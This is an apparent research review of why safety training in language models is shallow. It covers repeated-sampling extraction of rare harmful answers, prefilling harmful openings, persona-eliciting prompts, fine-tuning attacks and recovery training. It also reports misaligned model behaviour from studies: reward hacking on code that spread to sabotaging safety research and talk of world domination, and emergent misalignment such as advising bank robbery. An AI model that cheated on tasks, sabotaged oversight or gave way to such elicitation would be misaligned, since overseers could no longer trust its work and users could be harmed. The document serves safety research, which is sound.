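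The results for Olmo-3-7B put a rough limit on how much false alarms could explain. The grader flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the model's requests, so false alarms affected at most that share. If they were spread evenly over the requests, the grader wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 answers. If it was equally accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, false alarms would explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points. The grader may have been less accurate on those answers, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy varies with the model, and a model that hedges more often gives a grader more chances to make mistakes. Still, it seems unlikely that false alarms account for most of the difference between the two models.

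The Llama 2 experiment points the same way. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.7% of answers could alone have produced the 50% figure, but the researcher read the answers and largely agreed with the grader about which were successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues suggest that safety training may provide "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion", though they leave open whether the extra successes are an artefact of sampling. Even the lowest figure, about 42%, is a large increase from zero, but it rests on one person's informal judgement of 50 requests to an old model.

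Grading errors distort measurements more than they hinder an attacker. Suppose someone asks a model for a phishing email 10,000 times, the model almost always refuses, and the grader is wrong once in 10,000 answers. The attacker has only a couple of flagged answers to read and can easily see which is a phishing email. Checking the answers is much harder for a request such as instructions for making a poison, because the person asking may not know enough to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one.

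### One persistent user or billions of queries

If a model has a 1 in a million chance of answering a request harmfully, a person who asks 100 times has about a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer. But a model that receives a million such requests a day will give one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. Most of those queries are harmless, but if 1 in 1,000 of 2 billion daily queries were such a request, models would still give about two harmful answers a day.

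These are different risks. The persistent user picks one request and repeats it, so what matters is p for that request and the number of tries. A company can notice 10,000 identical requests and close the account, but it has no such control over a model that people run on their own computers. The risk summed over all users is the chance that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

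This can be high even if no single user persists and no single query has a high p. How much it matters depends on the harm. One extra phishing email a day makes little difference, while one working plan for a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. Premise 4 is mainly about the persistent user, because a particular person can't recover at will an answer that turns up once a day somewhere in the world.

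Developers cannot run billions of test queries before releasing a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. They estimate p for each test query and look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, they find that for large n:

−log Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−b)

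The constants c and b come from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and under the rule it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a p of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 3 in 100,000, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 4 in 10,000. Developers could thus use a test of 1,000 queries to estimate the risk from queries that nobody has yet sent.

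Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of the tests measured only the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which saved computation but missed every other wording. In a smaller test, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. They correctly forecast whether any query would succeed in more than half of its tries 75% of the time, although searching for one word can misjudge answers, as any crude grader can.

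Importance sampling can estimate the probability of all the harmful answers the grader detects, rather than of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues made such estimates for 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions closely matched what they found. If a share F of requests have a p below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.9%, 1,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including one above the threshold.

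Both forecasts assume that future queries will resemble those in the test. This is reasonable for a large population of ordinary users, but much less so for someone determined to get a harmful answer, who will probably try different wording after a few refusals. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecast only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test.

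## Why safety training mostly changes the start of a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a response and leaves those of later tokens close to the base model's. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* calls this pattern shallow safety alignment. Chat models tend to begin their refusals in one of a few ways, and a response that begins differently often continues into the harmful answer. Someone who sends the same harmful request thousands of times is therefore mostly waiting for a response with an unusual opening.

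Safety training can make a harmful response rare by changing only its start. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so making one token very unlikely makes the whole response very unlikely. In an extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The model then never writes the answer on its own, but it completes the answer for anyone who supplies the first token.

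### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 to write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. At each position in those answers, they gave a base model and its safety-trained version the same preceding text and calculated the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

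Base models learn in pretraining that text usually continues as it began. If safety training doesn't change this, a response that starts harmfully will tend to stay harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers when given only a harmful request, but it gave them 42% of the time when researchers also supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

The same tendency makes refusals easy to produce. The Llama-2-7B base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma-7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

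A chat model differs from its base model in everything it learned as an assistant, so the divergence measurements do not isolate safety training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens at each position that a Llama base model favoured more than a chat model did. The count fell from about 45 to 35 over responses to harmful requests, and from about 30 to 25 over responses to harmless ones. Since it also fell for harmless requests, part of the early peak probably comes from learning to answer like an assistant.

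Qi and colleagues found better evidence that the opening matters by restricting changes to it. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they added a penalty that mainly limited changes to the first five tokens of the response, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

### Where harm is decided

Young (2026) offers a mathematical explanation in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* Suppose a model asked for a phishing email opens with "Sorry" 40% of the time, which always leads to a refusal. The other 60% of the time it opens with "Subject", which leads to a usable phishing email in nine cases out of ten and to a harmless warning in the tenth. Let Harm(y) be 1 for a usable phishing email and 0 for anything else. The proof follows the expected harm as the response unfolds:

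h_t = the average of Harm(y) over all the ways the model might finish, given its first t tokens

Before the first token, h₀ is 0.54. After it, h₁ is 0 if the token was "Sorry" and 0.9 if it was "Subject". The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.54. At every position, a particular token may change the expected harm a great deal, but the weighted average over possible next tokens equals the expected harm before that token. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

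Each token thus brings a surprise, h_t − h_{t−1}, which averages zero. The harm score of a finished response is h₀ plus all its surprises. Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared surprise:

I_t = E[ (h_t − h_{t−1})² ]

Surprises at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information summed over all positions equals the variance of the harm score. In the example, the variance is 0.248, and the first token accounts for 0.194 of it, or 78%.

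The next step is to find how training pushes on each position. The standard formula multiplies the harm score of a response by ∇ log p(y_t | y_<t), the change in the weights that would make token y_t more likely after the text before it, and adds this up over positions. Young splits the harm score into its surprises. Those from before position t are already fixed when the model picks token t, and the pushes towards the possible tokens cancel out on average, so these surprises contribute nothing. Those from after position t average zero whichever token the model picks. Only the surprise at position t remains:

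∇E[Harm] = Σ_t E[ Cov( h_t , ∇ log p(y_t | y_<t) ) ]

The covariance is taken over the possible tokens at position t. It can be large when those tokens lead to very different amounts of harm, as "Sorry" and "Subject" do, and it is zero when they all lead to the same expected harm.

If the first k tokens fully determine the harm score, the gradient is therefore zero at every later position. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. If the early tokens mostly determine the score, the gradient at position t is at most a constant times √I_t, so it is small at positions with little harm information.

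Finally, Young works out where training would settle if it minimised λ·E[Harm] plus the KL divergence from the base model, where λ is the weight given to harm. For small λ, the divergence at position t is at most of the order of λ²I_t. This matches the measured pattern of large changes where the text determines whether a response is harmful and almost none afterwards. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective, so better optimisation would not make it deeper.

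### How far the proof reaches

The result about where training settles holds only for small changes, but safety training is meant to produce large ones. If the reward gap between safe and harmful answers is 1, λ equals 1/β in the usual form of the objective, so a β of 0.1 means a λ of 10. Suppose that after a harmful opening the base model retracts 1% of the time, and that the reward is 1 for retracting and 0 for continuing. The small-change formula then gives a divergence of about 0.5 after that opening, while the exact formula for the optimal distribution gives about 4.6.

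The exact formula also undermines the claim that shallowness is optimal. If the grader counts a retracted answer as safe, the formula multiplies the odds of a retraction after a harmful opening by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This raises the probability of a retraction from 1% to 99.6%, so the ideal model would almost always recover. If the grader instead counts the answer as harmful because of how it began, the opening does settle whether the response is harmful, and the formula leaves the probabilities of later tokens unchanged at any β.

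A better explanation is that training rarely includes responses in which the model could learn to recover from a harmful start. Qi and colleagues point out that RLHF scores responses the model itself generates. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever starts a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalised for failing to recover from one. If 1 response in 1,000 opened harmfully and the model retracted 1 in 100 of those, it would produce one retraction in 100,000 responses.

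Young's gradient formula includes this effect because it averages over openings the model itself produces. If training cuts the frequency of "Subject" from 60% to 1%, the harm information in all later tokens falls from 0.054 to 0.0009. The gradient result therefore holds despite the objection, but it describes how training stalls before reaching the best distribution.

The small-change result treats each position as if it had its own parameters, but a language model uses the same weights at every position, so training that changes the first token also changes later ones. According to an analysis in an appendix to the paper that accounts for this, later predictions should differ from the base model's, but after a harmful opening the trained model should be about as likely to recover as the base model.

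Young did not test this prediction. Bach and colleagues provide half of the evidence needed to test it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence between the chat model and the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 after some 20 tokens, so the later predictions also changed. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, which suggests that much of the change has little to do with safety.

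Llama-2-7B-Chat still avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases after Qi and colleagues supplied the first 40 tokens of one. We would also need the base model's rate after the same openings to tell whether safety training gave the model this ability to recover.

### Shallowness without reinforcement learning

SFT on refusals doesn't use a harm score, but it can also change mainly the start of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to autoregressive consistency, meaning that once enough of a response is written, the base model is already nearly certain how it continues. In SFT, the upward push on the correct next token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.98 if "Sorry" starts with a probability of 0.02, but only 0.05 if a word in the middle of the refusal already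 has a probability of 0.95.

They prove that under this assumption, both SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens. The proof also requires the learning rate to stay below a limit that shrinks as training gets longer, so it too covers only limited changes to the weights.

The main assumption, that the base model is nearly certain of each token after the first few, holds only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. It rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off around 0.5. They argue that this is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well. The pushes towards different wordings can also cancel out over a large training set if its refusals vary in about the same way as the base model's own. But training on one fixed refusal would still change the probabilities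 of later tokens a good deal.

Qi and colleagues give a simpler reason. People who write example answers for SFT do not write ones that begin with harmful content, such as half a bomb recipe, and then refuse. Training therefore includes no examples of what to do after a harmful beginning, however long it lasts.

Bach and colleagues argue that SFT, RLHF and DPO are all shallow because they share a loss summed over tokens, with weaker gradients at later positions. The argument is less convincing for RLHF, where the reward also determines the size and direction of each update.

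Mathematics training, which involves no refusals, also has its largest effect early in a response. In *Sparse but Critical*, the predictions of base and trained models differed most near the beginning of a response after reinforcement learning, with a smaller rise at the end. SFT changed predictions throughout the response, but more near the start.

The content of the training examples may matter more than the algorithm. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used plain SFT, SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and ORPO (a preference method) to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. They then looked for the direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. In all three models, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from SFT with reasoning.

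ORPO produced the safest models in most of the study's tests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.2% of plain and disguised harmful requests after ORPO, compared with 34.3% after plain SFT and 6.7% after SFT with reasoning. But the ORPO training set was different and contained far more safety prompts, so the lower rate may not be due to the method. The study did not include on-policy reinforcement learning.

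Shallowness is therefore not unique to reinforcement learning, so finding it in a model does not show that reinforcement learning caused it. It does give some support to premise 2, that safety training works by reweighting. SFT can teach a model entirely new text, but base models already continue a refusal once it has begun, so shallow SFT on refusals does little more than make a familiar opening more likely. In practice that is close to reweighting, whichever algorithm is used.

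### Training a model to recover

If models fail because they are never trained to recover from a harmful start, developers can train them to do so. Qi and colleagues built training examples from a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such sets. Half the time the refusal came immediately after the request; otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

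| Length of the harmful opening supplied | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The trained model's predictions now differed from the base model's deep into harmful answers. When the researchers varied the randomness of sampling, recovery training cut the attack's success rate on the same requests from 54.9% to 11.3%. An automated search for adversarial prompts still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

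Young proposes a version for training with a KL penalty. It adds a cost at every position where, after a harmful beginning, the model fails to produce a word that starts a retreat, such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, the best possible probability of recovery is:

P(recovery) = σ( logit(p₀) + s )

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of recovering at that point, s is the strength of the penalty, logit(p₀) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Suppose the base model recovers 1% of the time, or odds of 1 to 99. A penalty of 5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. The new odds are about 1.5 to 1, so the probability of recovery rises to 60%.

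A KL-penalised reward multiplies the odds of whole answers in the same way, so the remedy is also reweighting, applied at many positions instead of mainly the first few. It therefore depends on what the base model can already do. If the base model recovers once in a million tries, a penalty of 5 raises this only to about 1 in 7,000, and an even chance needs a penalty of 13.8. SFT on recovery examples depends less on this, because the model doesn't have to produce a recovery itself before it can be trained on one.

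The penalty can also fade with depth. If it starts at 5 and shrinks by 5% per token, it falls to 0.4 by the 50th token, where it raises a 1% chance of recovery to only 1.5%. A constant penalty protects later positions but moves the model further from the base model. Young also notes that stopping mid-answer may sometimes be worse than finishing the answer with proper context.

A model may learn to recover from harmful text only at the points in a response where it was trained to do so. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after 50 tokens of a harmful answer, then placed harmful text partway through a refusal. The model continued harmfully in 18% to 34% of cases, depending on the length of the harmful text, compared with 4% to 21% when the harmful text came first. After training on harmful text at various points in a refusal, the rates were 3% to 6% when the harmful text came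 partway through and 7% to 21% when it came first. Extending safety training deeper into a response is therefore not enough on its own, because a model can still produce harmful content after refusing for many tokens.

### Models that reason before they answer

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that models make little use of the time that reasoning gives them to notice a harmful request before they answer. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b on harmful and harmless requests. Using a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whereas the token itself predicted almost nothing.

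Ri and colleagues tested whether later reasoning changed the outcome by cutting chains of thought short and sampling several answers from each. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers rarely differed in whether they refused. In 15% to 34% of the chains, the reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no detectable effect on the answer.

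Deciding early can be reasonable, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. But none of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones when reasoning was switched on. The study did not compare the models with their base models, so it does not show that safety training changed only the start of the response. Ri and colleagues leave open whether the early signal comes from pretraining or a later stage.

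Changing the start of a model's reasoning can greatly change how often it responds safely. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, made models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 72% of harmful requests on its own, but to only 35% when it continued from the reasoning of a much less safe 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model's rate rose from 14% to 51% when it continued from the larger model's reasoning. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, found that inserting a short reminder to think safely in the first one to three steps of reasoning was usually enough to make the whole response safe.

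However, the start of the reasoning does not always determine whether a model refuses. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes several partly aligned reasoning models whose tendency to refuse held up early in the reasoning but dropped sharply at its final tokens. A reasoning model in effect has two starts, one for its reasoning and one for its answer, and safety can fail at either.

Reasoning can also be harmful in itself. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *BEYOND SFT*, found that one reasoning model's final answers were safer than its full responses, including the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's safety score on requests involving deception was 0.71 with reasoning on and 0.90 with it off. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that covered both the reasoning and the answer. In an initial comparison on one model, this improved safety and mathematics, while SFT on the same dataset improved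 safety but left mathematics about the same. By Young's analysis, such a reward should also spread the training signal across the reasoning, because every sentence of it can still affect the score.

Recovery training also works with reinforcement learning, if the model starts from flawed reasoning. Peng and colleagues gave models unsafe reasoning to continue on harmful requests and overcautious reasoning to continue on harmless ones, then rewarded good final answers. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, this raised average safety scores by 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, and raised helpfulness on harmless requests by 7.8%. The jailbreak tests did not supply any reasoning, so the benefit extended beyond the situation practised in training. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a related method that restarts training from unsafe reasoning produced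 by the model being trained, so the starting points change as the model's mistakes change.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, use the fact that an early choice can steer a whole response. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then states whether it will comply or refuse, and then replies. They trained it with GRPO on conversations in which a harmful request emerges over several turns. In one version, they rewarded the model for stating the right decision. On average over five tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe replies 59.9% of the time originally, 66.3% with the new format alone and 90.4% after training. The trained model also refused more harmless requests, 20.4% compared with 10.0% on one test and 54.4% compared with 30.0% on another.

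Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one, using the same format, to find where training had changed it. The divergence was spread over the assessment rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. It peaked near the decision and faded during the reply, roughly as Young's analysis predicts when the decision determines the reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore change much more than an opening phrase if the outcome depends on a longer stretch of text.

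Replacing the stated decision still made replies safer or less safe, so the design delays the critical choice, but replies still depend on it. However, Ma and colleagues also report that training made the replies more resistant, not only the decision. That is hard to reconcile with the prediction that changes after the decisive point are unrelated to safety.

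## Characters learned in pretraining and the prompts that bring them out

Premise 4 also holds that prompts can recover harmful answers. Even if a model refuses the same request for a phishing email a thousand times, another wording might still produce the email. How far this is true depends on how a prompt changes the model's probabilities. One well-developed account of this treats the model as a collection of characters.

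Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer. A model has to imitate a scammer to predict the next line of a scam email, and a careful journalist to predict a consumer-advice column. Researchers use the term "persona" for a character that a model has learned to imitate. On this account, a base model has many personas, each with a weight, which is the probability that the model writes as that persona before it sees any text. Training may change the weights of whole personas instead of the probabilities of single responses.

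### A prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They sort a model's personas into a badly behaved group and a well-behaved group, and write the probability of any text s as a mixture of the two:

P(s) = w · P_bad(s) + (1 − w) · P_good(s)

Here w is the weight of the bad group, which can be treated as a single bad persona. Once there is a prompt, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model continues as the bad persona:

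new odds = [ w / (1 − w) ] × [ P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt) ]

If a prompt is 1,000 times more probable under the bad persona than under the good one, it multiplies the odds of the bad persona by 1,000. A prompt can raise the probability of a harmful answer on each attempt, whereas repeated sampling only adds attempts at the same probability.

The theorem scores every sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good) and makes three assumptions. The bad persona has a weight above zero. Its average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And in text from the bad persona, each further sentence provides on average more than d nats of evidence that the bad persona is writing, where one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Then for any small number ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more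 than about:

(1/d) · [ log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ]

The number of sentences needed to bring out the bad persona grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the persona's weight. If w is one in a million and each sentence provides one nat of evidence for the persona, about 14 sentences bring it to even odds, since log(1,000,000) is 13.8. Cutting the weight by another factor of a thousand adds only log(1,000), or about seven sentences.

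| Sentences of evidence | Chance of the bad persona, starting from 1 in a million | Chance of the bad persona, starting from 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 28 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

After the same thousandfold cut, someone sampling repeatedly would need a thousand times as many attempts to get a harmful answer. Even extreme suppression might not stop prompts from bringing out the behaviour. With a KL penalty of β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1, ideal training would divide the odds of a harmful answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so nobody would ever sample one. But if training did this only by lowering a persona's weight, a prompt could cancel the effect with 1,000 sentences that each added one nat of evidence for that persona. Those sentences would total roughly 20,000 words, which many models can accept in a single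 prompt.

Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for some common safeguards. If a developer places instructions to behave well before the user's text, the amount of text the user needs grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good persona, so the user needs more text in total. If the developer samples n answers and shows only the best, the user needs another log(n)/d sentences. For n = 1,000 and d = 1 nat per sentence, that is about seven more sentences.

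To estimate these numbers, Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the personas from a real model, so they used the chat model as the good persona and a copy fine-tuned to express the opposite attitude as the bad one. For agreeableness, they estimated about 20 nats of evidence per sentence, and the chat model's behaviour flipped after about three sentences.

The estimated evidence per sentence was five times smaller for the base model than for the RLHF model. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF lowers the weight of bad behaviour but makes it more distinct from the rest. If training cut a persona's weight from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million and raised the evidence per sentence from one nat to five, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from 4.6 sentences to 2.8. The behaviour would be rarer but easier to bring out. Support for the conjecture is thin,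 because it comes from stand-ins for the personas and from attitudes such as agreeableness, not from harmful instructions.

There is separate evidence that models treat prompts roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a Bayesian formula to the way models learn from examples in a prompt. It has terms for the initial weight of each task and for how efficiently the model learns from each example. The formula accurately predicted when prompts would bring back behaviours that post-training had suppressed, both in small models trained on artificial data and in instruction-tuned models.

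### Where the theorem can fail

Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires more than that a model shows a behaviour with a probability above zero, although they describe it as covering any such behaviour. A model that picks every token at random gives every phishing email some probability, but no prompt can make one more likely, because the model's output doesn't depend on earlier text. Safety training could in principle leave harmful answers in a similar state, possible but not part of any character.

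Wolf and colleagues point out that one can always split a model's text into better and worse sources. Finding a bad persona that behaves badly after every prompt is much harder. A scammer, for example, still gives honest directions to the station. If the bad persona is harmful only some of the time, bringing it out does not guarantee a harmful answer.

The evidence also has to keep accumulating. If the first sentence provides one nat and each later one half as much as the last, the total never exceeds two nats, so even an endless prompt multiplies the odds by no more than 7.4. If the nth sentence instead provides 1/√n nats, the slower decline only delays the result, and a persona with a weight of one in a million reaches even odds after about 58 sentences instead of 14. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to evidence that declines as a power law, as it does in this second case.

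They also note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model. This would help only if the prompts needed to bring out harmful behaviour were longer than the ones ordinary users send. A limit of three or even 14 sentences would make an assistant nearly useless.

The most questionable assumption is that training leaves the evidence in a prompt unchanged. Wolf and colleagues analyse a finished model, but a developer can collect prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well. The model then learns to associate such prompts with the good persona too, so they become weak evidence against it. Reducing the evidence from one nat per sentence to 0.1 raises the length needed in the example from 14 sentences to 138, whereas making the bad persona a thousand times rarer adds only seven sentences. Prompts unlike those in training might still provide as much evidence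 as before.

Training can make harmful persona instructions less effective even without targeting them directly. In an OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They then tested the model on health questions with an instruction to act as a harmful medical adviser. Its average score fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the score of a comparison model trained with the same amount of compute fell from 0.395 to 0.144. An instruction to act as a helpful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trained model still responded to persona instructions. The training may have lowered the weight the model gives to harmful personas before it reads the prompt, or it may have made each sentence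 of the prompt weaker evidence for such a persona. Tests with prompts of different lengths would help separate these explanations.

The theorem covers only the model's next sentence. It does not guarantee that a long answer will stay harmful, or that the model can write working malware.

### Anthropic's persona selection model

*The persona selection model*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, extends this way of thinking from prompts to training. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. A user who chats with Claude is mostly interacting with that character. Anthropic describes each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Training shifts weight toward possible versions of the character that would have given the rewarded answer and away from those that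 would have answered differently.

Some of the support comes from training with surprisingly broad effects. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Cheating suggests a subversive or malicious character, and such a character would do those other things too. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, the model no longer expressed this desire, because cheating on request is not a sign of malice. In another experiment that Anthropic cites, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century, for example that the United States had 38 states.

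Models also make mistakes that only a human character would make. Claude once offered to bring Anthropic's employees their snacks in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature that is active in stories about characters facing ethical dilemmas is also active when the Assistant faces one.

Much of this explains results after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so someone could have used the same theory to predict that training on insecure code would not make a model malicious. A defender can fairly reply that the training examples insert security holes for no apparent reason in answer to ordinary requests, which looks more like malice than carelessness. But the theory still makes a firm prediction only once someone has decided what kind of character an example suggests.

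An Anthropic experiment counts against the strictest version of the theory. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a dangerous request, and had the model continue the user's message instead of replying as the Assistant. The model gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the harmless question and 1% to the other. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's replies. Anthropic suggests that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or that the model as a whole may have acquired preferences.

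Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave. It is unsure whether post-training also gives models goals that belong to no simulated character, and whether the persona account will remain accurate as post-training grows, as it did substantially in 2025. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas. For example, neural networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples to imitate.

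### Features for villains and for the assistant

OpenAI's experiments test the account more directly by looking inside the model. They concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, when someone needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

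They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million separate features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the harmful training and strengthened each one to see what it did. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

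Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. They infer that training probably drew on something the model already represented, because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example.

On-policy training made a version of o3-mini without safety training much more misaligned than the standard version. Safety training made no such difference when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on written examples. We would expect both results if a model is a mixture of personas. On-policy training can reinforce a bad persona only when the model happens to write as that persona, so a low starting weight for the persona slows the process. Fine-tuning on written examples supplies the bad answers whatever the starting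 weight.

In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupré la Tour examined the features that had weakened most. Many related to explaining things, giving advice and answering questions. The one that weakened most was especially active at the marker that opens each assistant message. Strengthening it again brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

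The weights in a mixture sum to one, so if villainous characters gain weight, the helpful assistant's weight should fall, as it did here. However, weakening the assistant features in the original model did little to make it malicious. This also fits a mixture with many characters, since most of the weight the assistant loses could go to harmless ones.

Other researchers have traced these features back to pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found directions in Olmo 3's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil and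 sycophancy. These directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the finished assistant's activity still brought out the traits.

The same study shows that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without its harmful persona weakening. SFT caused most of the fall in Olmo 3's unsafe answers to plain requests, but it did not make the evil direction less effective. The evil direction lost effectiveness mainly at the DPO stage, and RLVR added little. From the DPO stage onward, Orgad and colleagues could also damage the model's underlying ability to write harmful answers. Reinforcement learning was not the main cause of either change in this model family.

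A feature's activity is not the same as a persona's weight, and a single villain persona is too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of these patterns. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that training may make a model react more strongly to personas in general but more weakly to one attribute, a combination that raising or lowering a single weight would not produce.

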